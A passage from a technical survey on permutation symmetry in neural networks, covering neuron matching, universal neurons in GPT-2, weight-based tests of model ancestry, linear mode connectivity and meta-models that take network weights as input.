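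Another method in *Git Re-Basin* uses the training data to look for the permutation of network B's neurons that gives the lowest loss when B is averaged with network A. Permutations are discrete, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to them. The method therefore keeps a set of freely adjustable weights. At each step it finds the permuted version of B closest to these weights, averages it with A, and computes the loss. It then applies the resulting gradient to the adjustable weights, as if they had been averaged with A instead. This method found the best permutations of the three methods, but by a fairly small margin, and it required a very large amount of computation.

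One could also train a separate model to predict matchings. Training examples with known answers are easy to make by shuffling a network's neurons and adding noise to its weights. But separately trained networks may not have the true one-to-one matching that these examples always have, so a model that does well on the examples might still fail on real pairs.

### Matching three or more networks

Matching networks in pairs can give contradictory results. For example, neuron 1 in network A may match neuron 2 in B, which matches neuron 3 in C, which matches neuron 4 in A. The simplest way to avoid this is to match every network to one reference network, so that any two neurons correspond if they match the same reference neuron. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) did this with collections of 100 networks before training a model to generate new weights. Matching helped with very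 large networks but made little difference for moderately sized ones.

Matching every network to a single reference makes the result depend on which neurons that reference happens to have. If B and C share a neuron that the reference lacks, their copies of it may be matched to different reference neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues instead match each network in turn to the average of all the others, and repeat until the matches stop changing. They used this method to combine up to 32 networks.

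In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023) matched two very wide image classifiers to a third and found that the two also matched each other well enough to average. The averages still worked after the researchers deliberately changed many of the neuron pairs. Matching therefore doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful for averaging, so a working average is weak evidence that any particular pair of neurons is matched correctly.

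The choice of method matters more when matching three or more networks. Ito and colleagues report that weight matching can then work better than learning permutations from the loss. A learned permutation is optimized for one pair of networks, with no constraint that it be consistent with a third.

### Sorting as a cheap alternative

Sorting the n neurons by some number, such as the length of the neuron vector, takes about n log n steps and needs no second network. It always recognises an exact shuffled copy if no two neurons tie, but it is unreliable for networks that are only similar.

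Suppose we change the example network's first neuron to (1.01, 0, 1) in one version and its second neuron to (0, 1.01, 1) in another. The order-free distance between the versions is only 0.014. Sorting by length, longest first, gives

- (1, 1, −1), (1.01, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) for the first version
- (1, 1, −1), (0, 1.01, 1), (1, 0, 1) for the second

The entry-by-entry distance between these sorted lists is 2.01, more than a hundred times the order-free distance.

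Near-ties like this are unavoidable in wide layers. If the numbers used to sort 3,072 neurons follow a normal distribution, neighbours near the middle are less than a thousandth of a standard deviation apart. Changing the number for one of these neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the neuron about 120 places. So even if two networks had learned nearly the same neurons, sorting would pair most of them wrongly.

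When two orderings have almost the same score, a small change in the weights can abruptly change the best assignment. The order-free distance changes by at most the amount the weights move, so it is safer to rely on than the match for any single neuron.

### How close matched networks are

An assignment algorithm always returns n pairs, whether or not the paired neurons are similar. Ito and colleagues measured how much weight matching reduced the distance between separately trained image classifiers.

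| Network and dataset | Distance before | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, small photographs | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| MLP, clothing images | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| MLP, handwritten digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

If the two networks have equal lengths and a cosine similarity near zero before matching, these reductions correspond to similarities of about 0.13 for the first two rows and about a third for the MLPs. Some of this similarity is due to chance. A random vector with 1,536 entries has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with its best match among 3,072 other random vectors, the size of a GPT-2 small layer.

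The search may have missed better orderings, so the true order-free distances could be smaller. Ito and colleagues found that the pairing mainly lined up the directions with the largest singular values, which have the most influence on a layer's output. The networks seem to share their most important directions but not most of their individual neurons.

### How many neurons recur in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same data from different random initializations. For each neuron in one model, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest correlation.

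With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate highly with a neuron even if they don't have the same role. The researchers therefore mixed the other model's neurons at random within each layer and again found the highest correlation. They subtracted this baseline from the original highest correlation and averaged the difference over the four other models. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5.

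In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, and many had a clear role. For example, some responded to words that begin with a particular letter, and one responded to medical text. Their best matches were usually at a similar depth in the other models.

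*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the measurement on 5 million tokens during the training of five GPT-2 small models. The table shows the share of universal neurons at three thresholds of excess correlation.

| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

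The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. The share grew only slightly after the first quarter of training, and more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Both projects let several neurons share the same best match, so a strict one-to-one matching would give the same share or a lower one.

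Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others had minimal effect. This would mean that GPT-2 small's predictions hardly depend on about 94% of its hidden neurons. That is surprising enough to need confirmation before anyone concludes that the predictions depend mainly on the universal neurons.

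Two models may have learned the same things even if few of their neurons recur, since the same information can be spread over different combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover features from such combinations, but their hidden units also vary between runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched features one-to-one between autoencoders trained from different random seeds and found partners for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096, and only 54.5% in one of 32,768. These figures are not comparable with the GPT-2 figures, which concern separately trained language models and use a different criterion.

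### Testing whether two models share ancestry

Because separately trained models have few neurons in common, a good match between two models is strong evidence that one descends from the other or that both have a common ancestor. Developers can use this evidence to enforce licences, and auditors can use it to trace a published model's origin.

The matching test of Zhu and colleagues, which separated related from unrelated Llama models, works as follows:

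1. For each MLP, compute the cosine similarity between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
2. Solve the linear assignment problem, which gives each neuron i a partner π(i).
3. Compute the rank correlation r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (n(n² − 1)). It is 1 if every neuron's partner has the same number, and near 0 if the pairing is random.
4. Turn r into a p-value, and combine the p-values of all the MLPs.

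The last step requires the results from different MLPs to be independent. They are independent for unrelated models, because the neurons of each MLP can come in any order regardless of the order in the others.

Comparing outputs is less reliable than comparing weights. Code Llama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than do those of the first Llama model, which Meta trained separately. Zhu and colleagues also used the weights to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

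This test fails when the neurons have been shuffled. For the example network and its copy, the partners of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1 and 2, so r = 1 − 6 × 6/24 = −0.5, although the matching is perfect. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for gated MLPs that does not use the neurons' numbers. They match the neurons once by the values the gate weights produce and once by those the ungated weights produce, then compute the rank correlation between the two matchings. A shuffle has to move a neuron's gate and ungated weights together, so it changes both matchings in the same way and preserves their agreement.

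All related pairs among the 21 Llama models gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ in this test. The values for 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, although no proof guarantees this. The test also worked when the researchers replaced one MLP in a fine-tuned model with a new one, twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the original.

The results for unrelated models also provide evidence about how often neurons recur. A neuron with a clear counterpart in the other model should get the same partner in both matchings. If this happened for 4% of the 11,008 neurons in one of these MLPs, the rank correlation would be about 0.04, and that layer alone would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The results showed no such correlation. Recurring neurons are probably either rarer in these 7-billion-parameter models than in GPT-2 small or in different layers in different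 models, in which case a layer-by-layer comparison misses them.

Both tests detect only inherited weights. If a developer trains a new model from randomly initialized weights to imitate another model's outputs, Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent, even though the developer has copied the other model's behaviour.

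## What averaging two networks shows about neuron order

A matching algorithm always returns a full set of pairs, so researchers need a separate way to judge the match. The usual test is to average the two networks' weights after matching and measure how well the averaged network performs. If neuron i does the same job in both networks, the averaged neuron should do that job too. But an average can also work when the neurons don't correspond.

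### The loss barrier

The average of two weight settings θ_A and θ_B is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The loss barrier describes the worst point on that line:

barrier = max over λ of [L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. ("Mode" here means a low-loss weight setting that training can reach.)

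The example network and its reordered copy both have a mean squared error of 0 on the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1). The loss rises to 1 halfway between them, where the weights are averaged, so the barrier is 1. The averaged network does worse than one that always outputs 0, which would have a loss of ½. After the neurons are matched, the two networks have identical weights and the barrier is 0.

The expression in brackets is zero at both ends of the line, so the barrier cannot be negative. The barrier is therefore zero whether the loss stays level along the line or dips below both ends.

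### The permutation conjecture

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if networks are wide enough, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds have no loss barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. The many separate low-loss regions would then, in effect, be permuted copies of a single region.

The weaker version of the conjecture is that every pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them. The stronger version is that each network has a single reordering that removes its barriers to all the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* distinguishes the two and reports finding no earlier formal statement of the stronger version.

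Ito and colleagues give the basic intuition that if reordering neurons makes two weight settings nearly equal, their average is nearly equal to both and should work as well as they do. But matching neurons shortens the distance between separately trained networks by only 7% to 20%, so near-equality can't fully explain the cases where averaging works.

The original evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between random reorderings of one network, and found no clear difference. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the result would be the same if barriers separated all solutions, including ones that no reordering could align. Entezari and colleagues also searched for good reorderings directly, but the search took days and lowered the barriers only modestly.

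### Tests on image classifiers

The matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* made a direct test possible. Ainsworth and colleagues matched pairs of separately trained classifiers, and the table shows how this affected the barrier.

| Network | Images | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 | Handwritten digits | Zero |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Clearly positive at standard width, much smaller in wider versions |
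| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Clearly positive at standard width, zero in very wide versions |
| ResNet-50, standard width | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 67% lower than without matching |

ResNet-20 needed about 32 times its standard width, or roughly a thousand times as many weights. The conjecture covers only networks that are "wide enough", but few people would train one this wide for this task. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that a wider ResNet-50 would also do better on ImageNet.

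Matching also failed for VGG networks trained on handwritten digits, for some MLPs trained with unsuitable learning rates, and for networks early in training. The failures early in training may be due more to the search method than to the networks, since Frederik Benzing and colleagues found that a permutation computed at the end of training can also connect the two networks at their random starting points.

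These failures don't refute the conjecture, because a better permutation may exist among the vast number that nobody has tried. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width.

Merging networks can lower the loss without raising accuracy. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five digit classifiers, the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% compared with 98.5% to 98.7%, but it was less confident when it was wrong.

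### Repairing the averaged neurons

Averaging can damage a network even when the neurons are well matched, because it can reduce the variance of their preactivations (the inputs to their nonlinear functions). In the first hidden layer, an averaged neuron's preactivation is exactly the average of the two original preactivations. If the originals have equal variance and correlation r, the average has (1 + r)/2 times that variance. When r = 0.4, 70% of the variance remains. If every layer lost the same share, about 3% would remain after ten layers.

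Keller Jordan and colleagues (2022) called this effect variance collapse. Their remedy, REPAIR, rescales the values inside the averaged network. It matters most for networks with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each neuron's value and divides by a stored standard deviation. After averaging, the stored numbers no longer match the neurons' values, so one has to recompute them by running data through the network. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for ResNet-50, and found that networks with LayerNorm can be averaged without this step.

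Repair makes an averaged network more useful, but a low barrier after repair depends on the rescaling as well as the neuron order, so it doesn't show that permutation alone separated the two networks.

### When a high barrier is misleading

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them however their neurons are ordered. This is true of the example network and its second form, which reverses the signs of all the incoming weights. Both output 1 at the input (2, −1), but averaging them in the six possible orders gives networks that output either 0 or 1.5 there.

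Rescaling neurons can make the barrier arbitrarily large. A ReLU neuron with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 0.1 computes the same function as one with incoming weight 0.1 and outgoing weight 10, but averaging them makes both weights 5.05, and the output is about 25.5 times larger than that of either original. Reordering cannot help because there is only one neuron, but normalising the scales would. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) also derives cases with unbounded barriers.

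Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a counterexample with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The inputs are points in a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" when x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Multiplying out both networks shows that they compute the same function everywhere in the square:

f(x₁, x₂) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)

The answer is "yes" when f is zero. Network A applies the x₂ test in its first layer and the x₁ test in its second, and network B does the reverse. The neurons in each layer can be ordered in two ways, which gives four possible averages. Two of them give "no" everywhere, and the other two give "yes" whenever x₁ ≤ x₂. All four are wrong on a quarter of the square.

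This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training finds, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand. But it shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee low barriers, so any low barriers between trained networks depend on what training tends to produce.

A barrier can also reflect a real difference in function. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which language models separated by barriers had learned different strategies for generalising. One cannot tell from a barrier alone whether it comes from such a difference, an unremoved symmetry or a poor match.

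### Aligning whole transformers

Permutations are not enough for transformers because the residual streams of two separately trained models have different bases. If one model represents a feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71), no relabelling of coordinates makes the two directions equal, but a rotation does. Theus and colleagues therefore align two models with three kinds of transformation:

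- a permutation of the hidden neurons in each MLP
- a permutation of the heads in each attention layer
- one orthogonal matrix O for the whole residual stream

To find O from the weights, they collect each model's weights along the residual stream in a matrix, R_A or R_B, and minimise ‖R_A − R_B O‖. A singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A gives the exact solution. Their other method, learned matching, needs more compute. It starts from this alignment and adjusts all the transformations by gradient descent. At each step they mix the two models with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6 and lower the loss of the mixture. Each transformation leaves the second model's function unchanged.

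The tests used small vision transformers, which classify images, and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Alignment | Vision, 10 classes | Vision, 100 classes | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching by weights, with O | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
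| Learned, only permutations of the stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with O | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of changing the basis. Allowing rotations of the stream removed the remaining barrier in the vision models and about three quarters of it in the language models. The language models' remaining barrier of 0.41 is still substantial, since it means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about a third lower at the worst point on the line. The language-model result comes from a single pair of small models.

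Learned matching hardly changed the permutations of neurons and heads that weight matching had found. Its improvement came almost entirely from small corrections to O. The barrier that remained after weight matching was therefore mostly due to the stream's basis, and better neuron matching would probably have helped little.

The learned-matching result shows that one model has an equivalent form connected to the other by a straight path of low loss, as the conjecture's extension to transformers requires. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has a counterpart in the other model, because gradient descent chooses the 130,816 free parameters of the orthogonal 512 × 512 matrix O to give the averaged network low loss.

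### Averaging very wide networks without matching

For very wide networks, even the reordering can be unnecessary. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of separately trained image classifiers, widened by factors of up to 32, without matching their neurons. The table shows the accuracy lost by averaging, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across pairs.

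| Network | Images | Width | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Handwritten digits | 16× | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| MLP | Clothing | 16× | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 4.9 ± 4.4 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 ± 1.6 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 2.9 |

The loss barriers without matching were also small, between 0.01 and 0.09, but only after the researchers multiplied the averaged network's outputs by a constant. They chose the constant using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. This scaling doesn't affect accuracy because it never changes which class gets the highest score.

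The spreads are too large to conclude that matching makes ResNet-20 worse. More importantly, the averages worked without matching. They also kept high accuracy when Ito and colleagues first shuffled one network's neurons, so the two networks had not ended up in the same order by chance.

A version of the example network shows how this can happen. Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of 100 hidden neurons. A has the example's three neurons in positions 1 to 3, B has them in positions 4 to 6, and all other neurons are zero. Averaging halves every weight, so the neuron (1, 0, 1) becomes (½, 0, ½), which contributes ¼ ReLU(x₁). Each set of three neurons contributes ¼f, so the averaged network computes ½f. Doubling its output restores f exactly, although no active neuron in A has the same position as its counterpart in B.

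The order of B's neurons hardly matters here. If we shuffle them at random, the chance that none of its three active neurons shares a position with one of A's is about 91%. With only six positions it would be 5%. Width helps because it makes the two networks' active neurons less likely to share positions.

Ito and colleagues argue that something similar happens in their trained networks. With z_A and z_B as the outputs of layer ℓ in the two originals, the averaged network's output at that layer should be about

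(½)^ℓ (z_A + z_B)

At the last layer this is a scaled-down average of the two networks' outputs, so the averaged network acts like an ensemble, which lets both networks predict and averages the results. The formula holds exactly for networks without biases under two conditions. ReLU has to act on the average of the two networks' hidden values as if it were linear, which it does when their active neurons don't overlap. And each network's weights, after the first layer, have to turn the other network's hidden values into zero. The second condition removes the cross terms when we multiply out the average:

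½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

Here z_A and z_B are the values from the previous layer, and the last two terms vanish.

Both conditions are easier to meet if the weight matrices have low rank, because such matrices map most directions to zero. In the wide networks, most neurons in the second hidden layer received inputs close to zero, and the active neurons of separately trained networks overlapped less as the width grew. Low rank and mostly inactive neurons occurred together in the experiments by Ito and colleagues, who acknowledge that low rank does not by itself make most neurons inactive.

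Weight decay encourages low rank, so varying it can test the explanation. When Ito and colleagues lowered weight decay from their usual 0.003 to 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 no longer met the two conditions, and large barriers reappeared. Ainsworth and colleagues got a barrier of zero for a matched ResNet-20 of the same width. Differences in training may also explain this result, since they used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a different kind of normalisation.

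A low barrier may therefore arise because the neurons correspond or because the networks mostly use different neurons. Averaging again after randomly reordering one network's neurons helps distinguish these explanations. If the average still works, its success is not evidence of correspondence. If only the matched average works, as in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments and in the small transformers, the matching has found some real correspondence, although individual pairs can still be wrong. Ito and colleagues tested only image classifiers, most of them on simple datasets, so it is unclear whether large language models can be averaged without matching at any practical width.

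### Networks without interchangeable neurons

One can design a network so that its neurons are not interchangeable, instead of reordering them after training. Some standard components already restrict reordering. Group normalisation, for example, groups neurons by index, so moving a neuron to another group can change the network's function.

Derek Lim and colleagues (2024) do this deliberately by fixing a random subset of each neuron's incoming weights. The fixed weights are the same in every training run, and only the others change. Bürgin and colleagues write the resulting weight matrix as

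W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

where W holds the trainable weights, D is 0 at the fixed positions and 1 elsewhere, and F holds the fixed values. Other choices of F and D describe related designs. In *syre*, for example, F adds a fixed random number to every weight, while D stays close to 1 so that all the weights remain trainable.

In the example network, we could fix neuron 1's weight from x₂ at 0, neuron 2's weight from x₁ at 0, and both of neuron 3's incoming weights at 1. Training could then still produce the network in its original order, but not in any of the other five. Lim and colleagues proved that fixing weights this way removes all the permutation symmetries if every neuron has at least one fixed weight and no two neurons have the same set of fixed positions.

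### Symmetries that survive on the data

The theorem concerns all possible inputs, but a network only receives inputs from its data. If a neuron receives no input from one pixel of an image, it can often get nearly the same information from neighbouring pixels. Two neurons with different fixed weights may therefore still be able to replace each other on every image the network receives.

Bürgin and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs that carry only two signals, s and t:

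x = (s, εs, t, εt)

Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 only the second and third. To respond to s with strength 1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1, while neuron 2 needs a weight of 1/ε. If ε = 1, the two neurons can swap roles without needing larger weights, even though the symmetry is formally broken. If ε = 0.1, the swap requires weights of 10, and if ε = 0, it is impossible.

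Training tends to favour small weights, especially with weight decay. Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure how much a swap would increase the sum of the squared trainable weights. Suppose every weight is trainable, as when D contains only ones. If a₁ and a₂ are the total incoming weights of two neurons and v₁ and v₂ their fixed parts, all restricted to the directions in which the data vary, their formula reduces to

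cost of swapping = 2(a₁ − a₂) · (v₁ − v₂)

If two neurons have fixed parts (3, 0) and (0, 3) and total weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), their trainable parts are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping the totals would require trainable parts of (−2, 3) and (3, −2), which raises their sum of squares from 2 to 26. If both fixed parts are zero, the swap leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Neurons get consistent roles across training runs when all such swaps greatly increase this sum, which requires large fixed weights that differ along directions present in the data.

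The number of independent directions in the data, k, also matters. For m neurons with random fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues proved a lower bound, proportional to √k · m^(−2/k), on the smallest difference between two neurons' fixed parts. In a low-dimensional space, many neurons can't all be far apart. The researchers trained networks with 64 neurons and large fixed weights on artificial data, then averaged pairs of networks without first matching their neurons.

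| Directions in the data (k) | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

Each loss is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the differences are large and in the predicted direction. The same reasoning may explain why Lim and colleagues found that fixing only the biases doesn't work. Biases differ along a single direction, so many neurons end up with nearly the same fixed part.

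In the experiments on real images, Bürgin and colleagues found that formally breaking the symmetry did not always break it in effect. They trained MLPs on handwritten digits and ResNets on CIFAR-10 with some of the weights fixed. Fixing these weights at zero formally broke the symmetry, but averaging without matching still gave a high barrier. Matching lowered it about as much as in ordinary networks, so the neurons had still taken different roles in different runs. When the fixed weights were large and random, the MLPs could be averaged without matching, and the ResNets could to some extent.

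Comparing activations also tested the neurons' roles directly. With large fixed weights, the neurons' given order scored almost as well as the best permutation, while random permutations scored much worse. This is better evidence of correspondence than a low barrier, because two networks that used different neurons would fail this comparison.

### What fixed roles cost

Large fixed weights give a neuron the same role in every run partly because they determine most of what it does. If the trainable part is small compared with the fixed part, a ReLU neuron is active for nearly the same inputs in both networks. Its output then changes almost linearly along the line between the two networks' weights, which keeps the barrier low.

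The same restriction limits what the network can learn. A neuron can move away from its fixed part only if its trainable weights are large, which training discourages. Bürgin and colleagues proved that when the trainable parts stay small, a network with one hidden ReLU layer remains close to a random-feature model, in which the hidden neurons are random and only the outgoing weights are trained. Such models cannot approximate certain functions well, including some that ordinary networks can represent easily.

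The proof does not establish how much accuracy a practical network would lose, and a moderate fixed scale may be a reasonable compromise for some tasks. But developers would have to choose the scale before training, so these designs cannot help with the ordinary MLPs in existing models.

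## Models that take weights as input

A meta-model takes the weights of another network (the base model) as input and predicts something about that network, such as its accuracy or its training data. Han and colleagues describe trained weights as a new kind of data because public repositories now hold so many trained models.

Meta-models might also find hidden behaviour, because they take the weights as input and the weights determine the output for every input. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that common interpretation methods depend on a particular set of inputs, so they can miss behaviour that only very unusual inputs trigger. He cites earlier work by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who used meta-models to detect backdoors in image classifiers.

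A simple meta-model reads the weights as one long list. The example network has six different lists, one for each order of its neurons. A standard meta-model's design doesn't guarantee the same output for all six, so the meta-model has to learn this from examples. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, so any training set can contain only a tiny fraction of its lists.

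Atkinson's test on very small recurrent networks shows how many examples a meta-model can need. Each network had about 5,000 weights and had learned either to accept any run of a's or to accept only runs of even length. The meta-model had to tell which rule a network had learned. Its mean squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. He did not try removing the effect of neuron order in this test, so it is unclear how much of the need for training data came from the symmetry.

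### Training on reordered copies

The simplest remedy is to augment the training data with copies of each base model that have the same label but randomly reordered neurons. Atkinson tested this on image classifiers. He started from SqueezeNet, a pretrained network with 1.2 million weights, replaced the last 400,000 with random values, and retrained the network to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of image. He did this 60,000 times. A transformer with 400 million parameters then took the seven retrained weight matrices as input and predicted which kind of image the network recognised.

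Without augmentation, the transformer overfitted quickly, and the correct answer was among its top ten predictions for 47% of new networks, compared with 1% by chance. Including up to 400 reordered copies of each network in the training data raised this to 86.2%, and the top prediction was correct for 71.3%. These copies cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the meta-model must have learned to depend less on neuron order in general. However, augmentation doesn't guarantee that it gives exactly the same answer for every ordering.

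Atkinson also tested the meta-model on networks he had trained to recognise two kinds of image. Its top ten guesses included at least one of the two kinds for 56.0% of these networks, but included both for only 8.1%.

In another test, he reordered neurons without moving their other weights to match. This breaks the network's function but leaves all layer-wide weight statistics unchanged. If the meta-model responded only to the function, its accuracy should fall to chance, and if it used only the statistics, its accuracy should stay the same. Scrambling one layer lowered the accuracy but left it far above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. Atkinson concludes that the meta-model's behavior falls between these two cases.

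Another possible reason it still did well is that all 60,000 networks have the same pretrained early layers. The features that the first retrained neurons take as input therefore have the same meaning in every network, so those neurons' incoming weights may reveal what the network recognises even when their outgoing connections are scrambled.

### Building the symmetry into a layer

A meta-model can also treat all orderings alike by design. Suppose that both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix W can be reordered. A general linear layer computes each entry of its output as a weighted sum of all the entries of W:

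H(W)_jk = Σ_pq θ_jk,pq W_pq

For the layer to be equivariant, each coefficient θ_jk,pq must stay the same when we renumber the rows j and p in the same way, and likewise the columns k and q. Renumbering can turn any two different rows into any other two different rows, so the coefficient can depend only on whether p equals j and whether q equals k. This leaves four coefficients: one for the entry itself, one for the rest of its row, one for the rest of its column, and one for everything else. We can write the same set of maps as

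H(W)_jk = d W_jk + c (sum of row j) + b (sum of column k) + a (sum of all entries)

A general linear layer on 32 × 32 matrices has 1,024² = 1,048,576 coefficients, while this layer has four. With c = d = 1 and a = b = 0, it turns ((1, 2), (3, 4)) into ((4, 5), (10, 11)). Swapping the rows of the input swaps the rows of the output.

In a whole network, the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next refer to the same neurons. If W_jk connects neuron k to neuron j, the output for W_jk can therefore also include the sum of neuron j's outgoing weights, the sum of neuron k's incoming weights, and the sum of the entries in each other matrix. Zhou and colleagues proved that these terms, with similar ones for the biases, give every equivariant linear map when all neurons can be reordered, including the inputs and outputs.

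In practice, a network's inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, so more maps are allowed. The number of coefficients then grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs, which can be impractical. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a version that uses the smaller set of maps and adds a code for the position of each input and output. They describe their full version as mathematically equivalent to a layer that Aviv Navon and colleagues published in the same year, 2023.

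These layers are linear, so a meta-model alternates them with nonlinear functions that act on each entry separately. Each entry can hold several numbers, so for the example network, the meta-model's first layer can store each neuron's outgoing weight next to its incoming weights. The incoming weights from x₁ are 1, 0 and 1, and the outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −1. The nonlinear step can approximate their products, 1, 0 and −1, and the next layer can add these up to get 0, the first entry of W₂W₁, which cannot be computed from layer-wide statistics.

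Zhou and colleagues used their meta-models to rank the small convolutional networks of Unterthiner and colleagues by predicted accuracy. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, τ was 0.934, compared with 0.915 for predictions based on layer-wide statistics. Ignoring ties, the meta-models ranked about 97% of pairs in the right order, compared with 96% for the statistics. For networks trained on SVHN, the gain in τ was larger, from 0.843 to 0.931.

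### Treating the network as a graph

An equivariant layer of this kind has to be designed for a particular architecture, but a graph network can take networks of different shapes as input. The base model becomes a graph in which each neuron is a node that holds its bias, and each weight is an edge between two nodes. The graph network updates every node by the same rule. For each of the node's edges, it computes a message from the edge and the node at the other end. It then adds up these messages and combines the sum with the node's current state. The order of the neurons doesn't matter because the messages are summed.

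Message passing in a graph network resembles how the base model computes its output. If the message is weight times value, the update only has to add the bias and apply the nonlinear function. However, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* that a graph network normally updates all layers at once, before the earlier layers' values are ready.

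They illustrate it with a network that has one neuron per layer and no nonlinear function. Its weights are 3 and 5 and its biases are 2 and 1, so the correct output for an input x is 1 + 5(2 + 3x). In the first round, the first neuron correctly gets 2 + 3x. The second neuron combines its bias with the first neuron's bias and gets 1 + 5 × 2 = 11. In the second round, it adds 5(2 + 3x) to 11 instead of to 1, so the result is too large by 10. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding the layers to the graph one at a time.

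A node that can hold several numbers could keep its original bias separately, so this makes training harder but doesn't limit what graph networks can compute. The layer-by-layer version predicted the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers with a τ of 0.936, practically the same as ordinary graph networks.

A graph can also encode the wrong symmetry. *Interfaces and Modules* reports that one published graph for attention layers allows reorderings that change the function by mixing coordinates from different heads, and excludes some reorderings that preserve the function.

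### What equivariant meta-models can compute

Equivariant designs restrict the calculations a meta-model can do, which might rule out some useful ones. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* proves that the main designs for MLPs, including those of Navon et al. and Zhou et al. and the two best-known graph networks, can all approximate the same calculations. The one exception is a design based on attention, which matches the others if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases.

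What the designs can approximate depends on the task:

| Result | Example | When approximation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that depend only on the function | Accuracy | Always |
| Numbers that reordering leaves unchanged | Sum of squared weights | If biases within each hidden layer differ |
| New weights, judged by their function | Editing an encoded picture | If biases differ and the network is large enough |
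| New weights, judged entry by entry | Choosing weights to prune | If biases within each hidden layer differ |

The proof for the first row uses the fact that these meta-models can imitate the base model's calculation on any input, so if none of them can distinguish two weight settings, the settings must give the same output for every input. The paper then applies a general theorem that a family of this kind can approximate any continuous function whose values are equal for settings the family cannot distinguish.

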